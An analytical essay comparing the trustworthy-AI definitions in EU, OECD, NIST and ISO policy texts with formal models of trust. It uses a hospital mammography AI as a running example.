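# Do policy definitions of trustworthy AI match any formal model of trust?

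## Trust, trustworthiness and the test of a match

Governments, expert groups and standards bodies use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people would be right to depend on. An expert group of the European Commission published guidelines under that name in 2019, and the phrase has since spread through AI policy worldwide. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper that grew out of discussions at George Washington University, finds no widespread agreement on its definition. The paper traces the disagreement to four worldviews, including one that treats trust as something to measure and another that treats it as a question of power. Meanwhile, psychologists, logicians and economists have built accounts of trust that are exact enough to calculate with. Comparing the policy phrase with those accounts requires some distinctions that everyday speech blurs.

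### Trust and its neighbours

Most philosophers treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A (the trustor) trusts B (the trustee) to do X (the task). An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* shows why. You might trust your neighbour to water a plant while you are on holiday, but not to look after your daughter. People also speak of trusting someone with no task in mind, and a few philosophers think this two-place trust is more basic, since an infant trusts its mother without thinking about what she should do. The three-place form fits clinical software better, and *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adopts it.

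Trust is a trustor's willingness, or decision, to depend on a trustee that might fail. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes perceived risk a condition of trust, so a person who sees no risk in depending on a system does not trust it, however often they use it.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a trustee that would justify trusting it with a given task. People may leave their keys with a charming but forgetful neighbour rather than a conscientious one, so the person they trust is not always the trustworthy one. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, describe trustworthiness as one of several influences on trust, alongside the trustor's expertise, personality and culture.

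Reliance means depending on something because it works predictably, with no assumption about its motives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out, people who rely on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but it has not betrayed them. The philosopher Katherine Hawley argues that trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment. If a colleague keeps bringing too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you are relying on the colleague's poor judgement of quantities. But once the colleague has promised you lunch, you have grounds for complaint if you go hungry. Other philosophers hold that trust depends on goodwill, and some of them conclude that people can rely on machines but never trust them.

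Warranted trust is trust that exists because the trustee is in fact trustworthy, and that would change if it were not. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts an AI because its screens look polished. A developer with a large budget tends to produce both good screens and good predictions, so the user may well be right about the system. But if someone secretly made the predictions worse, the user's trust would stay where it was. It is therefore unwarranted, even while the system works. The definition comes with a test: measure how far people trust the system, make the system better or worse, and measure again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. (Philosophers also use the word more loosely, for trust that rests on good evidence or that simply lands on a trustworthy person.)

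Professionals' responses to an AI system can depend only weakly on whether it is correct. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Another experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a milder effect in radiography. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was not, or by 9.6 among students. Both experiments measured what readers did, so they are primarily evidence about reliance and only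 indirectly about trust.

### What makes a model formal

The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone have a careful but informal theory of trust. They describe trust as a set of beliefs that the trustee can do the task, that it is willing to, and that the trustor needs the trustee or would do better with it. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, found the theory intuitive but thought it lacked a rigorous semantics, meaning rules that settle when a statement such as "the doctor trusts the AI" is true. They supplied such rules by expressing the beliefs as probabilities in a logic. A statement about trust in that logic is true or false of a given mathematical description of the situation, and in restricted cases a computer can check which.

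In a formal model of trust, the variables and rules are precise enough to derive whether, or how far, a trustor should trust a trustee. The three main families are socio-cognitive, probabilistic and game-theoretic. Socio-cognitive models treat trust as a set of beliefs about the trustee's ability and willingness, together with a goal of the trustor. Probabilistic models treat it as the probability the trustor assigns to the trustee doing the task. Game-theoretic models treat it as a choice whose result depends on the trustee's incentives.

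### A diagnostic AI and the people around it

A hospital might use an AI to read mammograms. The AI gives each image a score and flags the image as suspicious if the score reaches a threshold. A doctor sees the flag and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The hospital is the deployer, which the EU's AI Act defines as the party that uses the system professionally and under its own authority. The company that developed the AI and sells it under its own name is the provider. Both definitions are in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions. A regulator supervises the provider. The Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk, but under a 2026 amendment the resulting duties apply only from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

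*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) distinguishes patients' trust in their physicians, physicians' trust in the tool, and institutions' trust in the tool's safe integration. Adding the provider and the regulator makes five trustors, and "is it trustworthy?" is a different question for each of them.

| Trustor | Depends on | What the trustor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The AI's score for the image on the screen | Should this score change my reading? |
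| Patient | The doctor, and through the doctor the AI | Would they find a cancer in someone like me? |
| Hospital | The AI across all its patients and machines; the provider's updates and warnings | Does it work on our equipment, with a number of recalls we can handle? |
| Provider | The hospital's staff | Will they use it as the instructions say? |
| Regulator | The provider's test results and incident reports | Does the evidence support the provider's claims? |

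The answers can differ even for the same software. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, using the same threshold for all of them. It flagged 90.5% of the cancers on images from Siemens machines and 65.7% on images from Philips machines. The Philips group contained only 35 cancers, so the true figure could lie anywhere from about 48% to 81%, but the AI's scores were also clearly lower on those machines. The software carried the CE mark, by which a provider indicates that its product meets EU requirements. A regulator and a hospital with Siemens machines could therefore have been satisfied with it, while a hospital with Philips machines had good reason not to be.

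### Eight questions behind a claim of trust

A claim that someone should trust an AI is complete when it specifies who is trusting whom, for what task, under what conditions, with what at stake and on what evidence, as well as why the trustee would comply and how much is enough. Omitting each of these causes a different problem.

If no trustor is named, the hospital gets an answer only for its average patient. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on the records of 115,973 women from Britain's National Health Service. Overall, it found more cancers than the first human reader did. But the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had so few cancers that the researchers could not rule out a shortfall of 16 percentage points in that group, so the overall result does not answer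 the question for those women. The gap between the average patient and a particular patient can be even wider. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the case of a patient from an ethnic minority who knows that the developers trained an AI only on other populations and rightly distrusts its diagnosis.

A claim about trust should name the trustee and, if the trustee is software, give its version number. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that providers regularly update AI models that regulators have already cleared. A hospital that trusts "the AI" because of a trial may therefore be using a version that no trial has covered. A patient may trust her doctor without ever having heard of the AI. If the claim does not say whom she trusts, it is unclear who has let her down when a cancer is missed.

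Reading a mammogram can mean more than one task. The AI that Kelly and colleagues tested found 91.3% of cancers when they counted only those that screening had caught at the time, and 54.1% when they also counted those found over the following 39 months. The first human reader found 43.7% when the later cancers were included. A provider could truthfully report either of the AI's figures as its sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds. The AI's role is also part of the task. The software in the Swiss study is meant to assist a human reader, so a hospital that let it decide alone would be trusting it to do something its provider had not offered.

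Conditions can change even when the equipment stays the same. Kelly and colleagues used data from 2016 to set the AI's threshold for a 2023 live trial at two screening services, in which its output did not affect anyone's care. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. It was still good at ranking images from least to most suspicious, but the old threshold was no longer suitable. A hospital that relied on the old result without checking whether conditions had changed would have recalled two to three times as many women as its own first readers did.

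The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Blum and colleagues set a separate threshold for the Siemens machines, raising it from 23 to 37. I calculate from their figures that the AI then flagged about 1,250 fewer women and missed two more cancers. They had chosen the threshold with a formula that gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, the share of healthy women whom the AI correctly doesn't flag. Whether avoiding 1,250 false alarms justifies missing two cancers is a judgement about harm, and people who use the formula without making that judgement openly accept its equal weighting by default.

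The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had evidence from ten correct suggestions in a row. But an AI that errs one time in ten will produce such a run about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Jacovi and colleagues accept two sources of warranted trust: the system's reasoning, if the user understands it and finds it sound, and the system's record, if the test cases resemble the cases to come. If a claim does not state its evidence, readers cannot tell whether it rests on a good sales visit or a trial with 100,000 women.

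We can ask why the trustee would comply even when the trustee is software, because a company stands behind it. The provider of the AI in the Swiss study had published no detailed account of its training images. One of its executives told the researchers that most came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A hospital with Philips machines would want to know that before buying, but the provider might lose the sale by disclosing it. A hospital can't tell from test scores whether a provider will volunteer bad news, so it has to look at contracts, penalties and the provider's interest in keeping its customers.

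The remaining question is how much worse the AI can perform and still pass. Google's AI correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first human reader. Kelly and colleagues had decided in advance to count a shortfall of less than five percentage points as no worse, so the AI passed. A hospital that accepted a shortfall of at most half a point would have to fail it on the same results. If no limit is set beforehand, each side can choose one that suits it after seeing the result.

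### Three grades of match

Formal models differ in which of these answers they require. A probabilistic model can use a trustee's record without an explanation of why the trustee complies, while a game-theoretic model requires information about what the trustee gains and loses. A policy text therefore has to be compared with one model at a time, and each comparison has three possible results.

A policy definition matches a formal model most closely when its text uses the model's variables. Suppose a probabilistic account needs a task, a set of conditions and a minimum probability of success. A rule provides all three if it requires the AI to flag at least 85% of the cancers that come to light within 39 months, on every type of machine listed in the AI's instructions.

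A text matches a model more loosely if it can be translated into the model's variables. For example, "No more than five points below the hospital's first human reader" does not state a probability, but anyone with that reader's record can calculate one. The translator may do calculations and look up whatever the text refers to, but may not add a value of their own.

A text does not match a model if it leaves out a variable the model needs. For example, "The AI must be suitably accurate" sets no minimum, and a reader who fills in 85% has written a new rule. The ban on adding values is strict because a generous enough reader could otherwise find almost any model in almost any text. The same text can also get different grades against different models. The 85% rule fits the probabilistic account exactly but fails against a game-theoretic one, because it doesn't include what the provider would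 gain by breaking it.

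## How laws and guidelines define trustworthy AI

Most of the main policy texts on trustworthy AI are lists of good properties, and none contains a rule as exact as "flag at least 85% of the cancers". They differ mainly in who must follow the list and what happens to a company that doesn't. The European Union's list came early and spread widely. Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, credits the EU with being the first governmental body to describe the AI it wanted through "clear, identifiable, and verifiable requirements". The requirements are identifiable, but whether anyone could verify them depends on their wording.

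### Seven requirements and a glossary

The European Commission appointed 52 specialists to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. In their draft of December 2018, trustworthy AI had two components: respect for rights, rules and values, and technical robustness. After receiving more than 500 comments, the group made obeying the law a separate component. The European Commission's final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

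Seven requirements make the definition more specific. Stix counts all seven under the ethical component, so technical robustness appears in the definition twice, once as a requirement and once as a component. A hospital using a mammography AI would still have to decide much for itself after reading the Commission's summary of the requirements.

| Requirement | Operative words | What the hospital would still have to decide |
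|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | "proper oversight mechanisms need to be ensured" | Must a doctor read every image, or only the flagged ones? |
| Technical robustness and safety | "accurate, reliable and reproducible" | How many cancers must the AI find? |
| Privacy and data governance | "adequate data governance mechanisms must also be ensured" | May the provider keep the images to train its next version? |
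| Transparency | explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned" | What should a patient hear that a radiologist already knows? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | "Unfair bias must be avoided" | How large a gap in detection between ethnic groups is unfair? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | "AI systems should benefit all human beings" | Does a shorter waiting list make up for more false alarms? |
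| Accountability | "Mechanisms should be put in place to ensure responsibility" | Who answers for a cancer that both the AI and the doctor missed? |

An inspector could confirm that a hospital has a procedure for overseeing the AI. But to confirm that the procedure is "proper", the inspector would have to decide what proper means, and two inspectors could decide differently. The expert group did produce a tool for checking, an assessment list that it tried out in the second half of 2019 and published in final form in July 2020. But the list is a self-assessment, so the provider of the mammography AI would be assessing its own system.

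The guidelines apply trust to the whole arrangement in which people build and use an AI, not only to its software. They compare this with aviation and food safety, where the public rarely places its trust in a single component. For the mammography AI, the arrangement would include the provider's procedure for releasing updates and the hospital's training of its radiologists. Stix would go further and stop applying trust to the machine at all. She argues that people boarding a plane rely on the fact that it has passed its tests, and that if they trust anyone, it is the people who built and tested it. She worries that calling an AI trustworthy makes the system itself seem responsible for deserving trust.

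She also finds at least five meanings mixed together in the phrase, including trust that the technology functions safely, technology that is worthy of its users' trust, and technology that only seems worthy of it. In a clinic, an AI can easily seem trustworthy without being so. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had reason to see the AI as trustworthy after it gave them ten correct suggestions, but it then gave them wrong ones.

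The glossary at the end of the guidelines has a definition of trust, which the group took from a 2018 article by Siau and Wang, that could have kept these meanings apart. It defines trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. A radiologist who thinks highly of the AI but refuses to use it trusts it only in the first sense. The reverse is true of one who thinks it mediocre but is willing to rely on it at the end of a long shift.

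The seven requirements reflect little of this definition. Accuracy would be a reason to believe that a system is competent, and reproducible results would be a reason to believe that it is predictable. The word "integrity" appears in the requirements, but it refers to data that has not been corrupted. The requirement that AI benefit everyone is only loosely related to benevolence, since a provider could benefit patients while caring only about sales. No requirement concerns anyone's willingness to depend on the system.

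A trustor could still treat each requirement as evidence for or against some belief in the glossary. But the guidelines contain no rule for getting from a requirement to a belief, such as how accurate a mammography AI must be before a radiologist should believe it is competent. So although the definition resembles a socio-cognitive model of trust, the requirements are a separate list.

### The AI Act's purpose without a definition

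The EU's AI Act turned part of this programme into law. Under Article 1, as published online by the European Commission, one purpose of the Act is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Article 3 defines 70 terms in the amended version published online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, but "trust" and "trustworthy" are not among them. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis concludes that the EU's entire regulatory framework lacks a definition of trust. This is true of the Act, but not of the whole framework if that includes the 2019 guidelines, whose glossary defines trust.

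The EU AI Act refers to the guidelines in its preamble, whose numbered recitals explain the binding articles. *Recital 27* lists the seven requirements but rewords them and calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Its description of technical robustness covers coping with problems, resisting tampering and minimising unintended harm, but no longer mentions accuracy. It doesn't explain accountability. The binding Article 15 does require an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

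An early draft of the Act used "trustworthiness" in a quite different sense when it banned social scoring systems that rate the trustworthiness of people. Stix reports that ALLAI, an organisation founded by three members of the expert group, objected that the word was vague and asked what a person's trustworthiness was. The final ban refers instead to people's social behaviour and personal characteristics, though the Act still applies the word to AI.

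Elsewhere in the preamble, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 64*, high-risk systems must meet certain requirements "to ensure a high level of trustworthiness". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 123*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the same reason for a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets those requirements before it goes on sale. On this reading, a system is trustworthy once it has passed the assessment. Bareis finds the reasoning slightly circular, because the Act presents conformity with EU rules as the mark of trustworthiness without explaining what trust in AI would be. He adds that users will have to trust the providers and outside assessors who carry out the procedure.

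A provider's obligations depend on the risk class of its system. The Act bans a few practices, imposes its main requirements on high-risk systems, and requires disclosure that some other systems are AI or that they generated the content. For the rest, it relies largely on voluntary codes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165* expresses the hope that providers of lower-risk systems will adopt some of the high-risk requirements, which "may lead to a larger uptake of ethical and trustworthy AI".

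For a high-risk system, the Act answers some of the eight questions better than the guidelines do. It ties its requirements to the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The definition covers sales materials as well as instructions, so a provider can't promise a hospital more in its brochure than it accepts responsibility for in its manual. But the provider writes both, and if it lists only Siemens machines, the AI's weaker results on Philips machines fall outside the intended purpose. The hospital then has to notice for itself that Philips machines aren't covered.

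The Act also gives providers a financial reason to comply, which a list of principles cannot do. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and under the 2026 amendment for somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps, the limit is whichever is lower. A mammography start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000.

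The trustors themselves get less attention. Theducty that comes closest to addressing them concerns AI literacy, which includes the knowledge people need to make an informed decision about using AI. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but since 2026 they need only take measures to support its development. A hospital could now comply by offering its radiologists a course, even if they were still as easily misled afterward.

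### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements. It is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
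| Products and safety components under the laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation's preamble, the delay was partly due to late standards, which were supposed to give providers technical ways of meeting the requirements. Without them, providers would have had to work out for themselves what level of accuracy was "appropriate".

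Hospitals could wait longer than the table suggests. A mammography AI already on the market on 2 August 2028 comes under the requirements only if its provider significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Commission may also relax particular requirements where the medical device rules give equivalent protection. Mammography AI remains subject to those rules while the AI Act's requirements are pending.

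### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

If the Act never defines trustworthiness, its meaning has to come from the Act's other provisions. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that these provisions equate trustworthiness with acceptable risk, and that this rests on a simplistic idea of trust.

The EU expects regulation of AI's risks to raise trust, and trust to raise consumption and innovation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023). The Act classes systems by risk. Under its rule on risk management, *Article 9*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a high-risk system may go ahead if the risk that remains after safety measures "is judged to be acceptable". The EU thus treats a system with acceptable risks as one that people can trust, and expects them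 to trust it.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt compared this expectation with research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and found it doubtful. In the earlier version of their paper (2022), they warn that people's trust in AI may not match how trustworthy it is. People could avoid a safe system or accept a dangerous one, and a certificate of acceptable risk might not correct either mistake.

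The same objection applies to medicine. A regulator may accept some missed cancers because the screening programme saves lives overall. A woman deciding whether to attend wants to know about her own chances, and perhaps whether her doctor will still look at the image. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports the criticism that the Act neglects the relationships on which trust in healthcare depends. The woman might also accept the risk without trusting anyone, because there is no other clinic nearby.

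A defender of the EU AI Act could agree with Laux and colleagues that acceptable risk is not trust, and still argue that it could be a large part of trustworthiness. A law cannot make people trust a system, but it can regulate the properties that make the system trustworthy. If trusting a mammography AI means depending on it although it might fail, then whether anyone should trust it depends largely on how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. The Act's definition of risk combines the same two factors, the probability of harm and its severity.

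The defender can add that the Act helps people find out which systems deserve trust. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (2024), a paper on digital health, interprets the law this way and examines how its requirements relate to the components of trustworthiness. An epistemic environment is, roughly, the set of sources from which people can learn what they need to know. For instance, the Act requires providers to state their system's accuracy in its instructions, so a hospital can compare that figure with its own results. Trust based on such a comparison is more likely to be warranted than trust based on a polished interface.

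This reply answers the objection that risk is the wrong thing to ask about, but it does not settle who decides whether a risk is acceptable, or by what measure. Article 9 leaves the first judgement to the provider, which must also test the system against thresholds it has set in advance. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes borrowing a measure from safety law, where risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

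*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written while the law was still under negotiation, favoured amendments from the European Parliament that tied acceptability more clearly to what is reasonable. Article 9 of the final Act requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", with no mention of reasonableness. It also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", which depends on what engineers can do, not on cost.

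Even with the borrowed principle, someone would have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer, as with the threshold for the Siemens machines in the Swiss study. The Act does not set that number, so a provider and a patient could both apply it faithfully and still disagree about whether the AI is trustworthy.

### The OECD and NIST

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles cover "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" under five headings: inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The document defines "AI system" and "AI actors" (the people involved in the system's life cycle), but not "trust".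 Bareis calls the principles vague.

Under the principles, systems should "function appropriately" in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. For a mammography AI, foreseeable misuse would include a radiologist relying on the AI's flag instead of reading the image. But the principles set no standard for appropriate function, so no one can use them to fail a system for functioning inappropriately. They also do not bind companies, and a government that endorses them makes a political commitment with no penalty for breaking it.

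In the United States, the main text comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
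- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST's framework sets out how its characteristics of trustworthy AI relate to each other, which the European list does not. Validity and reliability are the base, because a system that doesn't do its job cannot be trustworthy, however private or explainable it is. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others. NIST also acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict, and leaves the organisation using the system to balance them for its own setting.

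Some of the definitions are nearly testable. The vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. NIST uses ISO's definition of reliability, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Bareis quotes an almost identical engineering definition that expresses reliability as a probability. With that change, a hospital could write "95% of days without a failed analysis, on Philips machines, for a year" and check it.

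But the framework does not set the 95%. NIST expressly declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because this depends on the organisation and the use. Two hospitals can therefore follow the framework fully and reach opposite conclusions about the same software. Elsewhere, NIST tried to be more exact about trust by drafting an equation for user trust, which it later withdrew.

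Presidents of both parties have used the word "trustworthy" in US federal AI policy. An order that Donald Trump signed in December 2020 promoted "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies, and Joe Biden's order of October 2023 had the word in its title. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The recommendation concerned the social values in the framework and did not propose changes to accuracy or safety. A government can therefore change the framework's definition of trustworthy AI without new evidence about any AI system.

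### A hundred guidelines, and who trusts whom in them

These texts belong to a much larger literature. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, merged the samples of five earlier surveys, added some documents they had missed, and removed duplicates. That left roughly 100 guidelines and similar documents from governments, companies and research bodies. The collection leans towards English texts, and some documents from the earlier surveys were no longer online. She also describes who trusts whom with words such as "most" and "rarely" rather than counts, so her review is better evidence of the variety than of exact proportions.

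The trustor is sometimes society as a whole. Companies and business associations tend to write about the trust of customers and users, which Reinhardt finds unsurprising. Citizens and employees appear only occasionally, and doctors mainly in guidelines about health and care. The trustee may be a technology, a robot, or the people who develop it, and one well-known set of principles concerns trust among AI researchers. Many guidelines don't distinguish between these relationships, so a hospital could easily mistake advice on winning customers' trust for advice on whether to trust a supplier.

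No single property defines trustworthy AI across the collection. Transparency comes up often, but so do safety, fairness, privacy, human rights and even economic growth. Reinhardt complains that trustworthiness has become an umbrella term for everything good, and that the guidelines rarely discuss what to do when two good things conflict. For example, a provider that publishes a mammography AI's training images might explain the system better but compromise the patients' privacy.

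She also finds gaps on the trustor's side. Most of the guidelines treat trust as something for companies and governments to build, and few discuss people withholding or withdrawing it. Most also overlook that trust involves uncertainty and vulnerability. A doctor who knew everything about how an AI would behave would not need to trust it, so transparency may reduce the need for trust even though the guidelines recommend it for increasing trust. The two effects can coexist because no explanation of a mammography AI will remove all doubt about the next image, and a doctor can use a partial explanation to decide how far to rely on the AI.

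One health document in the collection, which Reinhardt presents as an exception, comes closer to a real trustor's concerns. It includes questions about who developed the AI, what data they trained it on, and whether it will work well for a patient from a minority group.

We can ask the eight questions about the four main texts in a similar way. In the table, "open" means that the text leaves the answer to whoever applies it.

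| Question | EU guidelines | AI Act, for high-risk systems | OECD principles | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trusts? | Open; users and society in general | Open; deployers and affected people receive information | Open; stakeholders in general | Open |
| Whom? | The system, and the people and processes around it | The system, with duties on provider and deployer | The system, with AI actors accountable | The system, within an organisation |
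| For what task? | Open | The intended purpose, which the provider writes | Open | Open; the organisation describes it |
| In what conditions? | The whole life cycle, in general terms | Those in the provider's materials, plus foreseeable misuse | Normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions | Open; the organisation describes them |
| With what at stake? | Rights, safety and well-being, in general terms | Harm to health, safety and rights, by probability and severity | Rights, safety and well-being, in general terms | Harm to people, organisations and the environment, which the organisation assesses |
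| On what evidence? | A self-assessment list | A conformity assessment, with tests and documents | Open | Tests and measurements that the organisation chooses |
| Why would the trustee comply? | Open, apart from existing law | Fines and removal from the market | Open | Open |
| How much is enough? | Open | Risk "judged to be acceptable"; "appropriate" accuracy | No "unreasonable" risk | Open, deliberately |

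## The ISO definition and trust as a contract

International standards define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The EU, the OECD and NIST list properties that a trustworthy AI should have, but under this definition the properties depend on what stakeholders expect. That brings it closer to a formal model, because computer scientists have modelled trust in AI as the belief that a system will keep a contract, and an expectation is at least something like a contract.

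### One phrase in three documents

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), one of its advisory groups proposed the definition in 2019. The group first made an inventory of work on trustworthiness across many standards committees, then looked for common elements. Because the definition had to suit all of these committees, it was unlikely to mention a specific failure such as a missed cancer.

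Three ISO/IEC publications now use this definition. The first was the technical report TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). ISO/IEC JTC 1's AI subcommittee then added it to its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The third, TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), covers information technology in general. By October 2026, JTC 1 had also put a draft of a broader trustworthiness standard, ISO/IEC 31303, to a vote.

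According to the first note to the definition, the characteristics that matter depend on the sector, product, data and technology. The second note gives examples, 12 in TR 24028 and ISO/IEC 22989 and 15 in TS 5723. Only the longer list includes accuracy, which a radiologist would probably ask about first, and neither includes fairness or explainability. But "for instance" introduces both lists, so a system doesn't need every property on them, and a hospital may add others.

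The third note allows people to call services and organisations trustworthy as well as products. A hospital could therefore describe its screening service as trustworthy even if the AI alone was not. A fourth note, found only in TS 5723, says that verifiability includes being measurable and being demonstrable with objective evidence. None of the notes specifies how much of any characteristic is enough, and TR 24028 expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope.

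### The definition of trust that disappeared

TR 24028 also defines trust. Its definition, taken from a 2011 standard on software quality, is the degree of confidence a user or other stakeholder has that a system "will behave as intended". So trust is an attitude that comes in degrees, while trustworthiness is an ability of the system.

The two definitions also compare the system's behaviour with different things. A radiologist can be confident that a mammography AI will flag every image above its threshold, as its provider intended, and still expect it to miss too many cancers. TR 24028 does not specify whose intention counts. Its definition of trust doesn't mention risk either, so someone with nothing to lose could trust the AI as much as a patient does.

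ISO/IEC 22989 dropped this definition. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working group's comparison of AI standards, marks it as an early working definition that is now deprecated, and shows no replacement in ISO/IEC 22989. The standard's entries are also numbered in alphabetical order, and "trustworthiness" immediately follows "transparency", leaving no number for "trust". The matrix also marks TR 24028's definition of trustworthiness as deprecated, but ISO/IEC 22989 repeats that one almost word for word.

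TS 5723 changed in a similar way. Its original proposal, which the British Standards Institution posted as *Systems Engineering*, described a need to communicate "the level of trust in these systems". The introduction to the published version instead refers to communicating trustworthiness, so that stakeholders can judge for themselves whether a product meets their expectations.

Without a definition of trust, a standard has no term for people trusting a system too much. TR 24028 does warn that very reliable systems can lead people to rely on them too heavily, a warning repeated in its unchanged Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). If radiologists accept a mammography AI's wrong suggestions, a hospital needs to know about their trust in the AI as well as its abilities.

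### How the contract model works

Jacovi and colleagues model both sides. Their model has three variables: a human H, an AI model M, and a contract C, which is any explicit or implicit agreement about how M should behave. They then define four terms:

- **Trustworthiness:** M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of keeping C.
- **Trust:** H trusts M to keep C if H believes M is trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what M does.
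- **Warranted trust:** H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it.
- **Distrust:** H distrusts M if H believes M is not trustworthy to C and therefore refuses to be vulnerable to it.

To be vulnerable, H must regard some outcome as bad and think that it could really happen. Distrust is more than a lack of trust, since a patient who has never heard of the AI neither trusts nor distrusts it.

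The contract always applies in some context. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that it tends to be right about one kind of case and wrong about another, a user can learn when to follow it, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Likewise, a mammography AI might meet the contract "find nine in ten cancers" on images from Siemens machines but not on images from Philips machines.

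Jacovi and colleagues suggest taking contracts from the EU's seven requirements. They match the parts of each requirement with documents and analytical methods that could help people judge whether an AI meets them, though for some parts, such as having a fallback plan, they list neither. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, also read the model this way, treating fairness, privacy and robustness as separate contracts, each with its own criteria. The characteristics in ISO's notes could also be treated as separate contracts.

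Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust, a system's reasoning (intrinsic) and its record (extrinsic). Intrinsic trust requires the user to already have some idea of what good reasoning looks like. If an AI highlights part of a mammogram, a radiologist can judge whether that area looks suspicious, but most patients cannot, however clear the highlighting is.

The extrinsic route depends on the quality of the test. Its data must be correct and representative, conditions must not have changed much since, and the measure must reflect the contract. The last two requirements were not met in Kelly's study of Google's AI, which had an outdated threshold and two very different figures for sensitivity. A patient may also rely on an expert's opinion of the AI, but whether the expert deserves her trust is a question about people, which the model does not cover.

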